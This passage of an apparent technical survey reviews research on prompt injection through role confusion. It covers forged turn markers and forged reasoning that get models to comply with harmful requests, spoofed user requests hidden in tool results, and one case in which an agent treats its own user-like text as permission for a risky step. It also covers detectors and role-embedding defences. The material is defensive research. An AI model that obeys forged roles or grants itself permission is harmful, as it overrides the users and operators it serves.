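If role confusion causes prompt injection to succeed, attacks that cause more confusion should succeed more often. Ye and colleagues ran 1,000 attacks on a gpt-oss-20b agent summarizing a web page that contained a command to upload a file of secrets. They kept the command's wording the same but placed it in 212 different wrappers. Some stated that the command came from the user, some attributed it to a tool, and others imitated various models' turn markers.

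They measured the command's user score before the model wrote anything. Among the attempts with the lowest scores, 2% succeeded. Among those with the highest scores, 70% did. To check that the score wasn't merely a stand-in for what the wrapper claimed, they fitted a formula for the probability of success *p*:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = −2.16 + 6.01*U* + 0.84*D*ᵤ − 0.64*D*ₜ

Here *U* is the user score from 0 to 1, *D*ᵤ is 1 if the wrapper named the user as the source, and *D*ₜ is 1 if it named a tool. For a given claimed source, raising *U* by 0.1 multiplies the odds of success by about 1.8, so the score predicted success beyond what the claimed source alone did.

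A second attack imitated the model's private reasoning. The researchers took 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark and appended to each a forged piece of reasoning that concluded the request was allowed. Six OpenAI models each complied with at most 4% of the requests alone, but with the forged reasoning they complied with about 60% on average. Forgeries that gave an absurd justification, such as the colour of the user's shirt, worked about as well as plausible ones.

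The forgeries' success depended heavily on their style. When another model rewrote them in ordinary prose but kept their arguments, their success rate fell from 61% to 10%. On gpt-oss-20b, the forgeries' average score for the reasoning role fell from 79% to 29%. This is better evidence of a causal link than the correlation in the web-page test, because the researchers deliberately changed the style and kept the arguments the same.

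An agent can obey an injected instruction without being confused about its source. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) found in control tests that agents carried out a casual request as readily as one with forged authority. A successful injection alone is therefore weak evidence of how the agent perceived the instruction's role.

Disobedience doesn't settle whether a model believes the role label either. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu et al., 2026) tested eight models on conflicts between system and user instructions. Llama-3.1-8B followed the system message in only 10% of conflicts, but a probe on its activations predicted which instruction it would follow with 97% accuracy, compared with 80% for a prediction from the type of conflict and the wording of the prompts. In a smaller set of conflicts, adding a suitable vector to the activations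 raised compliance with the system message from 13% to 53%. These results show that a model can contain a usable signal about the conflict even when it nearly always follows the user. They don't show that Llama represented which message came from the system, because the probe predicts which instruction the model follows rather than the role of each message.

Models can also give a real label less weight than a written claim. Laddha and colleagues put an operator's instruction at the start of the conversation, either in the real system message or in a user message that only named the operator as its source. In tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, all 14 models followed the instruction over a conflicting one less often when it was in the real system message, by 6 to 49 percentage points. This may be partly because the templates also put the tool descriptions in the system or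 developer message, so the two versions differed in more than the label. In other kinds of tasks, the gpt-oss models followed the instruction more often when it had the real label.

### Forged requests compared with real ones

Models refuse some requests no matter who makes them, so a raw success rate is a poor measure of impersonation. To correct for this, Edelman and colleagues used a control in which the user requested each malicious AgentDojo task in a real message, after the model had finished an ordinary office task. In the attack, the user requested only the ordinary task, and a tool result contained a forged conversation in which the user then requested the malicious one. Any markers in the tool result reached the model as ordinary text. The final column gives the forged request's success rate as a percentage of the real request's.

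| Model | Real request (%) | Forged request (%) | Ratio (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 28.6 | 29.7 | 103.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.9 | 45.2 | 96.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 49.8 | 47.8 | 96.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.6 | 61.7 | 92.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.5 | 43.2 | 65.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.8 | 22.0 | 63.1 |

For four of the six models, a forged request was almost as effective as a real one. Claude Opus 5's ratio is above 100%, but the excess is within the margin of error, and the researchers doubt that forged requests really work better on it than real ones. The two lowest ratios also belong to Claude models, so the weakness varies even among one developer's models.

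The attacker in these tests could insert any characters into a tool result. AgentDojo normally escapes some of them, for example by replacing a line break with a code. With that default format, the ratio for GPT-5.4 fell to 86.6%, and the attack on Claude Opus 5 failed. With JSON, another common format, with line breaks and quotation marks escaped, the ratios were 82.6% for GPT-5.4 and 83.6% for Claude Opus 5. The format an application uses for tool results can therefore block a particular attack, but a different format may let it through.

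The researchers also built a test in which the user and the attacker both requested ordinary tasks, such as forwarding an email or changing a thermostat. Both sets of tasks came from the same pool, so the agent had no reason to find the attacker's task more suspicious than the user's. The attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time on five of six models and 72.5% of the time on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

A ratio near 100% doesn't by itself show role confusion, because a model that obeyed every instruction in every tool result would score the same. The large gains over plain text in *ChatInject* make that explanation unlikely for many models. Edelman and colleagues also asked models directly who had sent a passage. The models attributed part of a tool result to someone else only when that part came from an injection that had worked on them.

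### Content and structure as separate cues

A successful forgery usually sounds like a user and looks like a new turn. Edelman and colleagues separated these cues in a test they call "Who Said What". They gave a model a conversation, picked a few words that appeared in it exactly once, and asked whether the message containing those words was a tool result. They compared the probabilities the model gave to "Yes" and "No".

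In the version with misleading content, the researchers put the text of several real messages inside a single message, without any markers between them. A passage that sounded like a user could therefore appear in the middle of a tool result. In the version with false structure, every message contained random web text, so its style didn't indicate who had sent it. The only misleading cue was a set of imitation markers. For each model, they reported the most effective of several marker styles.

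Gemini 3.6 Flash was almost never misled by content, but it was misled by false structure. GPT-5.4 was wrong more often about misleading content than about false structure. Qwen3.5-27B was wrong every time in both versions. The results changed with the wording of the question, so they don't support a fixed ranking of the models, but they do show that resistance to one cue is a poor predictor of resistance to the other.

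### A correct rule that training does not single out

These errors are surprising because the correct rule is simple. To find a message's role, a model needs to look back to the most recent reserved start marker and read the role name after it. Edelman and colleagues proved that a transformer, the type of neural network behind these models, can do this with two layers.

In their construction, *r*ⱼ is +1 if the token at position *j* is the word "user", −1 if it is "tool", and 0 otherwise. The first layer looks back one token from each position. It sets *s*ⱼ to 1 if that token is a real start marker, and *f*ⱼ to 1 if it is an imitation in ordinary text. The second layer then gives each earlier position a score:

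score(*j*) = *κj* + *β*(|*r*ⱼ| + *s*ⱼ + *ηf*ⱼ)

It reads *r*ⱼ almost entirely from the position with the highest score. A role name directly after a real marker gets 2*β* from the second term, while a role name in the middle of a sentence gets only *β*. If *β* is large enough, the role name after the marker scores higher. The small term *κj* gives later positions a slightly higher score, so the most recent role name after a real marker scores highest.

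The number *η* determines how much an imitation marker counts. If *η* is 0, the network ignores imitations and always finds the true role. If *η* is 1, an imitation counts as much as a real marker, and the network reads whatever role name the attacker wrote after it.

With other settings, the same network can ignore role names and classify messages by their content. Each word *x* then contributes log(*D*ᵤ(*x*) / *D*ₜ(*x*)), where *D*ᵤ and *D*ₜ are its frequencies in user messages and tool results. A word four times as common in user messages as in tool results contributes log 4. If the average over nearby words is positive, the network classifies the message as the user's.

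| Rule | Ordinary conversation | Misleading content | False structure | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge by content | correct | wrong | correct | wrong |
| Accept real and imitation markers | correct | correct | wrong | wrong |
| Accept only real markers | correct | correct | correct | correct |

All three rules work on ordinary conversations, although judging by content can fail on an unusual message. The two marker rules are even harder to tell apart. When no conversation in the training data contains an imitation marker, *f*ⱼ is always 0 and *η* drops out of the formula. Every value of *η* then gives the same output, so the training data does not favor the correct one.

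The proof shows only that training can miss the correct rule. To test this in practice, the researchers trained small two-layer networks on artificial conversations, in stages that imitated a real model's training. In the first stage, 90% of the documents had no boundaries, and the rest marked them with ordinary tokens. The next stage used reserved markers. In the last stage, half of the conversations also contained messages whose content imitated another role, and the networks learned to respond according to the true role.

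Before the last stage, the networks handled ordinary conversations almost perfectly. Misleading content fooled them but false structure did not, and after the last stage this reversed. An attack that combined both cues worked before and after. The networks' attention, which shows which tokens they draw on, moved from the words of the message to the nearest thing that looked like a role label.

The design made this outcome more likely, since the first stage taught the networks that ordinary tokens can mark real boundaries. This is a reasonable model of web text, where many transcripts have typed speaker names. But real models train on far more varied data, so the researchers repeated the comparison with Qwen3.5-27B. They trained one copy to resist misleading content and another to resist imitation markers, then tested both on attacks that neither had seen in training. The table gives the percentage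 of correct answers about who sent a passage.

| Test | Original model | Trained on misleading content | Trained on imitation markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Misleading content | 0.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| Imitations of Qwen's own markers | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Imitations of other markers | 0.0 | 36.2 | 100.0 |

Each copy learned to resist new examples of the type of attack it had trained on. Training on imitation markers gave no protection against misleading content. Training on misleading content helped somewhat against unfamiliar markers, but not at all against imitations of Qwen's own markers, which an attacker would most likely use.

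### Whether more training would solve the problem

An obvious response is to train on both types of attack. Edelman and colleagues concede that the role spoofing they describe "may be entirely solved in future models" if developers add such examples. Their results are more encouraging than their general pessimism about extra training suggests. The copy trained on imitation markers also resisted marker styles that weren't in its training data. In the two-layer construction, conversations with imitation markers and correct answers are enough on their own to make the correct rule fit better than the wrong one. But the researchers trained each of the two copies of Qwen on only one type of attack, so their experiment doesn't show what a copy trained on both would do.

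Their remaining objection is that fixing known failures doesn't guarantee that the model has learned the correct rule. It may have learned another rule that also gives the right answers on the new examples. A developer who covers content and markers could still miss a third cue, such as position, which influences the system role in gpt-oss-20b.

Ye and colleagues make a related distinction between a model that perceives roles correctly and one that has memorized what attacks look like. The first would ignore an order in a web page because of where the order came from, however the attacker phrased it, while the second would recognize the usual phrasing but might miss a new one.

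Later results on the forged-reasoning attack fit both sides of this argument. According to Ye and colleagues, the leading closed models mostly resisted it by June 2026, so training had worked in practice. But the models seemed to do this by doubting any reasoning that didn't sound like their own, rather than by noticing that it had arrived in a user message. The researchers think this has a drawback, because a model that must check whether its reasoning is genuine can no longer simply act on its own conclusions, and its written reasoning then becomes a less reliable explanation of what it does. Similarly, a model that learns to suspect every request to upload a file will also hesitate when a real user makes one.

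More training will therefore probably stop the forgeries that developers know about, including new variations on them. Success rates on known attacks can't show whether the training also produces correct role perception. Role probes could help by showing whether the label had gained influence over the activations or the model had only learned to refuse.

Perceiving roles correctly would also matter when nobody is attacking. Ye and colleagues describe a known pattern in which Claude writes something that sounds like a user's command and treats it as a real instruction in later turns. An agent that needs the user's permission before a risky step could thus give itself that permission.

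### Comparing the known role with the perceived one

The server that assembles the input assigns each message its role, so the correct role is always known. Edelman and colleagues use this in a detector that compares the assigned role with the one the model represents internally and raises an alarm when they differ. If the model represents part of a tool result as something other than tool output, an attacker may have forged a turn.

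The first detection method tried was asking the model who had sent each passage. This detected every successful injection in both Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5-27B. However, the extra questions take a lot of computation, and an attacker can prepare for them. When the injected text also told the model to attribute everything to a tool, the detection rate fell to 0% for Gemma and 25% for Qwen.

A probe avoids both problems, because it reads activations that the model computes anyway and doesn't depend on what the model answers. For each token in a tool result, the detector calculates a score from the activations of all layers:

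*z*ₜ = *w* · *h*ₜ + *b*

The weights *w* and the constant *b* come from training. A higher score means the token registers less like tool output. The detector flags the message if its highest-scoring token exceeds a threshold. Averaging the scores would make the detector easier to evade, because an attacker could dilute a short forgery with pages of harmless text.

The training data contained no attacks or meaningful language. The researchers generated conversations with real role markers and filled the messages with random tokens, so a token's role depended only on the markers. Ye and colleagues had also kept style out of their training data, but they used single messages instead of whole conversations. They did not settle whether their probes could serve as detectors. In an exploratory test in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026), probes like theirs scored between 0.631 and 0.822,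 where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

On both Gemma and Qwen, the new probes detected more than 99% of successful role spoofing attempts at a threshold that produced no false alarms. They also caught all the injections that told the model to lie about its sources. In Edelman and colleagues' comparisons, the new probes outperformed the best of more than a hundred probes built by Ye and colleagues' method, as well as probes trained directly on examples of injections.

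Training on attacks has a known weakness that may partly explain the difference. According to *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026), a probe trained in the usual way can learn when injections tend to appear in a conversation, or how long and oddly formatted they are. It then raises false alarms on harmless text with the same features. Random conversations don't contain these patterns for a probe to learn.

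The test produced no false alarms, but its 2,156 conversations without attacks are too few to rule out a false alarm rate of one in a thousand. A busy agent could handle more conversations than that in a day. Harmless files might also confuse a model. For example, a saved chat log contains text that sounds like a user and may have markers around it, so a model could mistake it for a user's message even when nobody is attacking.

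The detector also detects only role confusion, so it misses attacks in which a model correctly identifies a tool result but follows the instructions in it anyway. The order hidden in the basketball results could succeed this way. These probes separate tool output from everything else, so detecting forged reasoning inside a user's message would require another probe.

Comparing the known role with the perceived role can also miss an attack when the server's record is wrong. When a harness labels an attacker's words as a user message, as in He and colleagues' coding agents, both roles are "user" and the comparison detects no mismatch.

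Finally, running the detector requires access to the model's activations. Only the provider has that access for a closed model, so application developers can't add this protection themselves.

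## Marking every token with its role inside the model

A role marker is a few tokens at the start of a message, and the rest of the message has no label. In a 5,000-token web page, the model has to infer the role of every later sentence from that marker. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argued in *Instructional Segment Embedding* that the marker's signal is likely to weaken in long inputs. They proposed labeling every token with its role instead.

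The server then passes the model a list of token ids, as before, and a second list with a role number for each token. Suppose 1 stands for the user and 2 for tool output. In the basketball example, every token of the search results has the number 2, including the tokens of the hidden order to send an email. Whoever wrote the order chose its words and therefore its ids, but the server fills in the role numbers from its own record of where the text came from. Every token of a forged turn in the results would also have the number 2.

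The model converts each role number into a role embedding, a vector or transformation that it applies to the token's representation. Researchers have proposed several versions, which differ in what they change and where in the network they change it.

### Adding a learned vector

Instructional Segment Embedding, or ISE, adds a second lookup to the one that gives each token id its vector. If *x*ₘ is the token at position *m* and *h*ₘ is its role number, the first layer receives

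*e*ₘ = *E*ᵗᵒᵏ[*x*ₘ] + *E*ˢᵉᵍ[*h*ₘ]

The first table has a vector for every entry in the vocabulary. The second has four vectors, one each for system text, user text, data from outside sources, and the model's own output. Training sets the values in both tables.

Wu and colleagues trained Llama-2-13B on Alpaca, a set of about 52,000 instructions with model answers, and then tried to make it print the word "hacked" by hiding instructions in the data. They used four kinds of injection, none of which appeared in the training data. With reserved tokens around the data, the model resisted 50.6% of the attacks on average. Adding role vectors raised this to 66.4%. The model's score on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, changed by less than a point.

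A wider test with 17 attacks showed that the vectors depended on the reserved tokens. The table gives the average percentage of attacks resisted. The versions without reserved tokens marked the parts of the prompt with ordinary text.

| Training data | Neither | Role vectors only | Reserved tokens only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without attacks | 24.8 | 24.5 | 24.8 | 51.0 |
| With attacks | 90.0 | 94.6 | 99.7 | 99.8 |

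When the training data contained no attacks, neither role vectors nor reserved tokens helped on their own. When it did contain attacks, the reserved tokens left almost no room for improvement. But when the attacker put an injection at both ends of the data, a placement that the training had not covered, the vectors raised resistance to the four basic attacks from 82.9% to 90.3%.

The team also trained Llama-3-8B on UltraChat, a set of 200,000 conversations, after using GPT-4o to split 10,000 of its prompts into system, user and data parts. Across three versions of this training set, role vectors raised resistance to prompt injection by 5 to 25 points. General helpfulness stayed about the same or improved by up to 4.1 points.

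Nina Panickssery and Christopher Ackerman proposed a similar method in *Role embeddings* (2025). According to Edelman and colleagues, the method also adds a role vector to every token, and it improved resistance to prompt injection.

### Rotating the data

Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, used a rotation instead of an added vector. Their design has two roles, instruction and data. Instruction tokens keep their usual vectors. For a data token, the model divides the vector into pairs of numbers and turns each pair by 90 degrees:

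(*x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃, *x*₄, …) → (−*x*₂, *x*₁, −*x*₄, *x*₃, …)

Suppose a token's vector has only two numbers, (3, 1). The token enters the network as (3, 1) when it is part of an instruction and as (−1, 3) when it is part of a web page. The two vectors have the same length, √10, and are perpendicular, because 3 × (−1) + 1 × 3 = 0. Both properties hold for every token. Adding a role vector instead does not guarantee either property. If the role vector for data were (0.5, 0), the same token would become (3.5, 1), which points in almost the same direction as (3, 1).

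The rotation effectively creates a second dictionary, like the one in Preamble's patent, but computes it from the first. Zverev and colleagues considered learning separate vectors for data but rejected the idea because it would have doubled the size of the token table and required huge amounts of training text with every token labeled by role. The rotation has no learned parameters, although the rest of the model needs further training to make use of it.

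They trained six base models of 7 to 13 billion parameters on a newer version of Alpaca that contained no attacks. For the comparison models, reserved tokens surrounded each part of the input, and a prompt explained which part was data.

The main test was SEP, a benchmark of 9,160 items. Each item has a small extra instruction, which the researchers place first among the instructions, where the model should carry it out, and then in the data, where the model should ignore it. Utility is the percentage of extra instructions that the model carries out in the first case. Separation covers only those items:

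separation = (carried out among instructions and ignored in data) / (carried out among instructions)

| Model | Separation, reserved tokens | Separation, added vector | Separation, rotation | Utility, reserved tokens | Utility, rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 68.7 | 68.5 | 81.0 | 38.8 | 39.1 |
| Llama 2 13B | 67.3 | 62.2 | 80.9 | 60.3 | 61.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 41.8 | 41.9 | 64.1 | 71.7 | 72.6 |
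| Qwen3 8B | 45.3 | 34.7 | 71.4 | 58.9 | 66.3 |

Mistral 7B had the largest gain in separation, 44.1 points, but its utility fell from 45.0% to 25.3%, so its separation score is based on only about a quarter of the items. Zverev and colleagues attribute the drop to a fragile test, since Mistral's AlpacaEval score rose slightly. That explanation doesn't fit Llama 3.1 8B, which lost 7.3 points of utility and 2.7 points on AlpacaEval.

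Rotation also made injections less successful. Averaged over the six models, the success rate fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on BIPIA's text tasks, which hide instructions in emails, web pages and tables. On the four attacks that Wu and colleagues had used, it fell from 45.6% to 28.1%.

In the same experiments, added vectors made almost no difference to those four attacks. On Llama 2 13B, they lowered the success rate only from 45.3% to 44.2%, whereas Wu and colleagues had found a gain of almost 16 points with the same model and attacks. The two teams used different versions of Alpaca and different prompt formats, so the benefit of added vectors may depend on such details.

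### Repeating the signal at every layer

After the first lookup, a transformer revises each token's vector in a series of layers, 32 of them in Llama-3.1-8B. A role signal that enters only at the start may weaken along the way. Kariyappa and Suh (2025), in *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations*, therefore gave every layer its own table of role vectors. In this design, called AIR, the vector *x*ᵢⱼ of token *i* on entering layer *j* becomes

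*x*′ᵢⱼ = *x*ᵢⱼ + *S*ⱼ[*k*ᵢ]

where *k*ᵢ is the token's privilege level and *S*ⱼ is the layer's table. The model adds one more role vector after the last layer. For Llama-3.1-8B this comes to 33 tables of three vectors with 4,096 numbers each, or about 0.005% more parameters.

Kariyappa and Suh trained three base models on ordinary Alpaca data, then on a version with injected instructions. In the second stage, they either showed the model correct answers or used preference training, in which the model learns from pairs of a good and a bad answer. Fixed attacks almost never worked on any of the trained models, whether the role signal came from reserved tokens, added vectors or AIR.

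The differences appeared under a gradient attack, which uses the model's parameters to find the most effective wording. The attack puts 100 random tokens in front of the injected instruction and changes them step by step to make the model more likely to print "hacked!". The table gives the attack's success rate in percent.

| Model | Second training stage | Reserved tokens | Vector at the first layer | Vectors at every layer |
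|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | correct answers | 38.0 | 48.1 | 4.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | preferences | 29.1 | 46.6 | 5.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | correct answers | 88.0 | 36.6 | 22.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | preferences | 32.0 | 7.7 | 1.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | correct answers | 77.0 | 19.9 | 11.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | preferences | 13.0 | 4.0 | 2.8 |

AIR had the lowest rate in every row. Kariyappa and Suh describe the improvement over the next best method as 1.6 to 9.2 times, but in the last row it is only 1.4 times (4.0% against 2.8%). The rates for models trained on correct answers may be too low, because the attack had 50 steps against those models and 200 against the others.

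The cost in general helpfulness was small. The largest loss was 4.2%, for Llama-3.1-8B trained on correct answers.

### Separating messages by position or by stream

Models also keep track of each token's position in the sequence, and the server controls this numbering too. Wang and colleagues used it in *The Illusion of Role Separation* (2025), which Edelman and colleagues describe as adding gaps between messages. The numbering could follow a rule such as

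*p* = *i* + *gb*

where *i* is the token's ordinary position, *b* is the number of message boundaries before it and *g* is the size of the gap. With a gap of 100, a message that ends at position 40 is followed by one that starts at position 141. Positions within a message always rise by one, so an attacker can't write a gap, however long the text.

A gap indicates that a new message has begun, but the model still has to read the marker or rely on the usual order of messages to identify the sender. Edelman and colleagues report that this training also improved resistance to prompt injection.

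In *Multi-Stream LLMs*, Su, Yang and colleagues (2026) replaced the single sequence with a table that has a column, or stream, for each role in the conversation. At every step, the model reads the next token in each input stream and writes the next token in each output stream. It can therefore start answering while the user is still typing, which was a main purpose of the design.

The token *y* at place *t* in stream *h* enters the network as

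*x*₍ₕ,ₜ₎ = *E*[*y*] + *s*ₕ

where *s*ₕ is a learned vector for the stream. Each stream counts its positions from zero, and each token can draw on everything in earlier rows of any stream. The format needs no markers between turns. Text that imitates a marker stays in the stream where it arrived, and the model has no experience of a marker that moves text from one stream to another.

Su and colleagues trained two base models on a version of Alpaca rearranged into system, user and assistant streams. The training data contained no attacks. Injections succeeded 42.2% of the time against Qwen2.5-7B and 41.9% against Qwen3-4B, compared with 76.0% and 80.7% for single-sequence models trained on the same data. Attempts to extract a password from the system message still succeeded about 96% of the time. Instruction following stayed about the same in Qwen2.5-7B and improved in Qwen3-4B.

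The researchers acknowledge that their models were small and had little training by current standards. They also trained a 27-billion-parameter model with ten streams, but used it to study how well outsiders could monitor its reasoning.

### A comparison on a single frozen model

The designs so far all involve retraining the model, so it is hard to tell how much of a gain comes from the role signal and how much from the training. Penman (2026), in *Semantic Overlays*, reduced this problem by leaving all of Qwen3.5-9B's own parameters unchanged. Small additional networks edit the vectors of marked tokens at every layer except the first:

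*h* ← *h* + *f*ⱼ(*h*)

Here *h* is the token's current vector and *f*ⱼ is the network for layer *j*. If *f*ⱼ ignored *h* and always returned the same vector, the design would amount to AIR without the retraining. The server marks text from outside sources, and the networks are trained to make the model answer as if any instruction planted in that text were absent. If no text is marked, the model behaves exactly as before.

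Penman trained several alternatives on the same data. The last two columns of the table give the success rates of attacks from TensorTrust, a collection of injections written by people, and AlpacaFarm, which uses the same four kinds of attack as the tests of ISE. All figures are percentages.

| Defence | Separation | Utility | TensorTrust | AlpacaFarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.3 | 92.5 | 35.3 | 99.0 |
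| Reserved tokens, with retraining | 98.1 | 68.4 | 7.7 | 0.0 |
| Constant vector at each layer | 98.4 | 92.9 | 13.1 | 2.9 |
| Semantic overlay | 98.8 | 93.1 | 6.4 | 0.5 |

Reserved tokens stopped these attacks about as well as the overlay did and somewhat better than constant vectors, but the model lost much of its utility. The retraining may have caused this loss, rather than the kind of label, because the two versions with role signals left the model's own parameters unchanged. The test also favored reserved tokens because none of the attacks included forged ones.

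Penman found mistakes in the scoring of both SEP and TensorTrust, including three in the TensorTrust software that Zverev and colleagues used. The figures in the table include corrections. On SEP, correcting the scoring raised the overlay's separation only from 97.2% to 98.8%. This high score is less impressive than it looks because the SEP items closely resemble the overlay's training data. The other tests shared no attack text with that data.

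The overlay is also the easiest of these designs to adopt. It runs in vLLM, and anyone who hosts Qwen3.5-9B can download the trained networks. Experiments with the other designs all used research versions of open-weight models.

### Forged turns and attackers who adapt

Edelman and colleagues say that the studies of ISE, role embeddings, position gaps and separate streams did not test injections with forged special tokens. This is accurate for ISE, but Wu and colleagues did test forged turns, in which the injected text contained a fake answer to the user's request, followed by a new instruction under a heading such as "### instruction:". Even for Llama-3-8B, whose real boundaries are reserved tokens, the forgery used plain headings rather than imitations of the model's own markers.

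The forged turn was the strongest of the four basic attacks on ISE. When the training data contained no attacks, Llama-2-13B resisted it 7.2% of the time with reserved tokens alone and 40.4% of the time when role vectors were added. Even with role vectors, the attack worked about 60% of the time, although every token in the forged turn had the correct role number.

Edelman and colleagues' list leaves out ASIDE and AIR, but both have the same gap. Zverev and colleagues tested the plain-text forgery. When they placed injections at both ends of the data, rotation raised resistance from about 30% to about 93% on Qwen3 8B, but only from 14.9% to 15.9% on Llama 3.1 8B. On Mistral 7B it lowered resistance from 98.1% to 76.4%. Kariyappa and Suh also tested a fake answer, but after training on injections, the attack almost never succeeded even against their models without role vectors.

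None of these tests shows what would happen with the attack that works best on current models, which combines imitation markers with text in a user's style. A role number should in principle help, even if a faulty tokenizer turned a typed marker into the reserved token. The forged marker would still have the same role number as the surrounding data, so its vector would differ from a real marker's.

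Attacks that adapt to the defence have had more success than fixed ones. Wu and colleagues used GPT-4o to rewrite injections repeatedly until they worked. Role vectors raised resistance to these attacks from 39.9% to 57.2% for the model trained on the basic version of UltraChat, but only from 65.4% to 69.7% for a model that had also been trained on attacks. Against adaptive jailbreaks, the models gave a safe answer at most 4% of the time, with or without the vectors. This is less surprising, because the harmful request in a jailbreak does come from the user and is correctly marked as user text.

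Zverev and colleagues reported no adaptive attacks on ASIDE. Such tests matter because a defence that stops fixed attacks may not stop adaptive ones. Against the overlay on AlpacaFarm, fixed attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time, but a gradient attack by someone with access to the parameters succeeded on 72% of 50 items. After Penman trained the overlay against such attacks, the rate fell to 14%. On a different benchmark, an attacker without the parameters, who used another model to rewrite each injection, succeeded in 10.8% of cases, compared with 97% when the model had no defence.

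The gradient attack can't change any role numbers. It searches for words that lead the network to obey even with the data mark applied. Penman states explicitly that no text can create or remove a mark, but text can influence the internal states that the model's response to the mark depends on.

### Who assigns the roles

Text can't alter the role numbers, so an attacker who wants to change them has to influence whatever assigns them. In ASIDE, the business that deploys the model divides the input into instructions and data. This is easy for an email assistant, where the user's request is always an instruction and the emails are always data. Zverev and colleagues don't cover general chatbots, where software would have to work out the role of each passage as it arrived.

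Coding agents are a harder case. When a harness passes an attacker's words to a helper agent as a user message, as in the agents He and colleagues tested, every token gets the number for the user role. The role embedding then conveys the wrong role more effectively than a single marker would. The same happens when a host assigns false roles on purpose.

Wu and colleagues tested the effect of wrong role labels. Giving outside data the user's vector lowered resistance to a simple injection from 82.2% to 76.4% in one model and from 87.0% to 76.9% in another. These drops are modest, perhaps because the markers around the data stayed the same. Giving the system message the user's vector lowered general helpfulness by 12 to 15 points, even without an attack, because the models had more trouble telling the standing instructions from the request.

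### Two or three levels for four roles

OpenAI's hierarchy of system, user and tool messages requires at least three levels, but ASIDE has only two, instruction and data. To test indirect injection, Zverev and colleagues marked the user's task as an instruction and the outside text as data. To test direct injection, they marked the system message as an instruction and the user's text as data. Each arrangement protects one boundary, while a conversation with a system message, a user and a web page needs both protected. If all of the user's text counts as data, the user also can't give the model instructions.

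AIR has three levels, but one is for the model's own output, and system and user text share another, so the levels can't show the model that a user is contradicting the operator. Su and colleagues' security tests had separate streams for system and user text but none for tools, and the researchers put all the injected text in the user stream. Of the designs with published details, only ISE had separate vectors for system, user and outside text in its main experiments, though the Alpaca tests among them merged system and user text.

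Adding more roles is simple in principle. ISE needs one more vector for each role, and a multi-stream model needs one more stream. For ASIDE, rotating by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees would give four versions of the example vector: (3, 1), (−1, 3), (−3, −1) and (1, −3). However, each role would be 180 degrees from one other role, and in tests on Qwen3 8B, separation was highest at 90 degrees and fell as the angle increased further. Zverev and colleagues suggest using other transformations for additional roles but did not test any.

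### Quotations and copies

A token's role number gives the role of the message it arrived in, even if the words came from somewhere else. If a user pastes an article into a request, every token of the article gets the user's number. The server can't correct this unless the application has recorded which part the user pasted. Role embeddings are well suited to using such a record because they can change mid-message without a marker in the text.

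A pasted article would ideally have one label showing that the user supplied it and another showing that someone else wrote it. Penman tested whether a model can read overlapping labels, using invented ones such as "underlined in blue" and "circled in red". When the same words had up to three labels, a model with overlay networks correctly named all of them 87.0% of the time, compared with 35.2% for a model with constant vectors at each layer. A constant vector can't adjust to changes other labels have already made. The labels had no effect on what the model should obey, so the test shows only that the model could read them.

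Text also loses its original mark when the model copies it. The overlay marks only the text that the server selects, so the tokens that the model writes have no mark. The training deliberately keeps marked text readable, and the model reproduced all 500 test passages exactly. An agent that copies a paragraph from a web page into its notes may therefore copy a hidden instruction without its mark. ISE gives the copy the number for the model's own output, which correctly shows who wrote the tokens but no longer shows that the words came from a web page. To keep that information, the application would have to track which outside text had influenced each piece of output.

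### Whether later layers keep and use the signal

Zverev and colleagues looked for the role signal inside Llama 3.1 8B by training a probe on each layer to tell instruction tokens from data tokens. In half of the examples, they put an instruction in the data so that the probes could not infer the role from the wording. With either rotation or added vectors, the probes were always right at the start of the network. Accuracy then fell to about the level of a model without role embeddings when vectors were added, but with rotation it stayed higher than in any other version.

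They also checked whether the model had learned to undo the change. They compared its activations on the last input token with those of the model without role embeddings, using a similarity measure that equals 1 when two activations point in the same direction. The similarity passed 0.9 by the ninth layer with added vectors, but with rotation it never exceeded 0.8 and ended at about 0.7. These results support Kariyappa and Suh's suspicion that a vector added only at the start loses its effect.

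Repeating the signal doesn't guarantee it will be strong enough. Kariyappa and Suh found that their usual starting values for the role vectors gave poor protection on Qwen2.5-7B, whose internal vectors are much larger than Llama's. They had to make the starting values five times as large.

A signal can also survive without affecting the answer. Zverev and colleagues left an injected instruction in the data but gave its tokens the vectors used for instructions. The model then followed the instruction almost twice as often, so the rotation clearly affected its behavior. But it also followed some injections whose tokens were correctly rotated.

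Training may explain part of this, because in ordinary examples all the cues agree and nothing teaches the model to prefer the role numbers. Edelman and colleagues found the same problem with real and imitation markers. Role embeddings give the model a cue that attackers can't forge, but the forgeable cues remain, including the style cues that cause role confusion. Examples in which the style and markers indicate one role and the role number indicates another would teach the model which to rely on. The attacks in Wu and colleagues' training data and in Kariyappa and Suh's partly did this.

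*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) sets a stricter standard, requiring a tag on each token that users can't write and that is "preserved through all layers and cannot be modified by the attention mechanism". The paper names ASIDE as an early example that provides exactly this separation, but ASIDE meets only the first condition. Users can't choose the rotation, but it is applied only once, before the first layer, and every later layer can change the result.

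AIR comes closer because each layer adds the role again, but no design can confine the influence of data to tokens labeled as data, since attention moves information between positions. To summarize a web page, a model has to carry content from the page's tokens to the tokens of its answer, which have the assistant's role number. An instruction on the page can move the same way. Su and colleagues suggest limiting which streams can draw on which others, but they did not test this, and the stream that writes the summary would still need access to the page.

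## Signed messages and where the signature is checked

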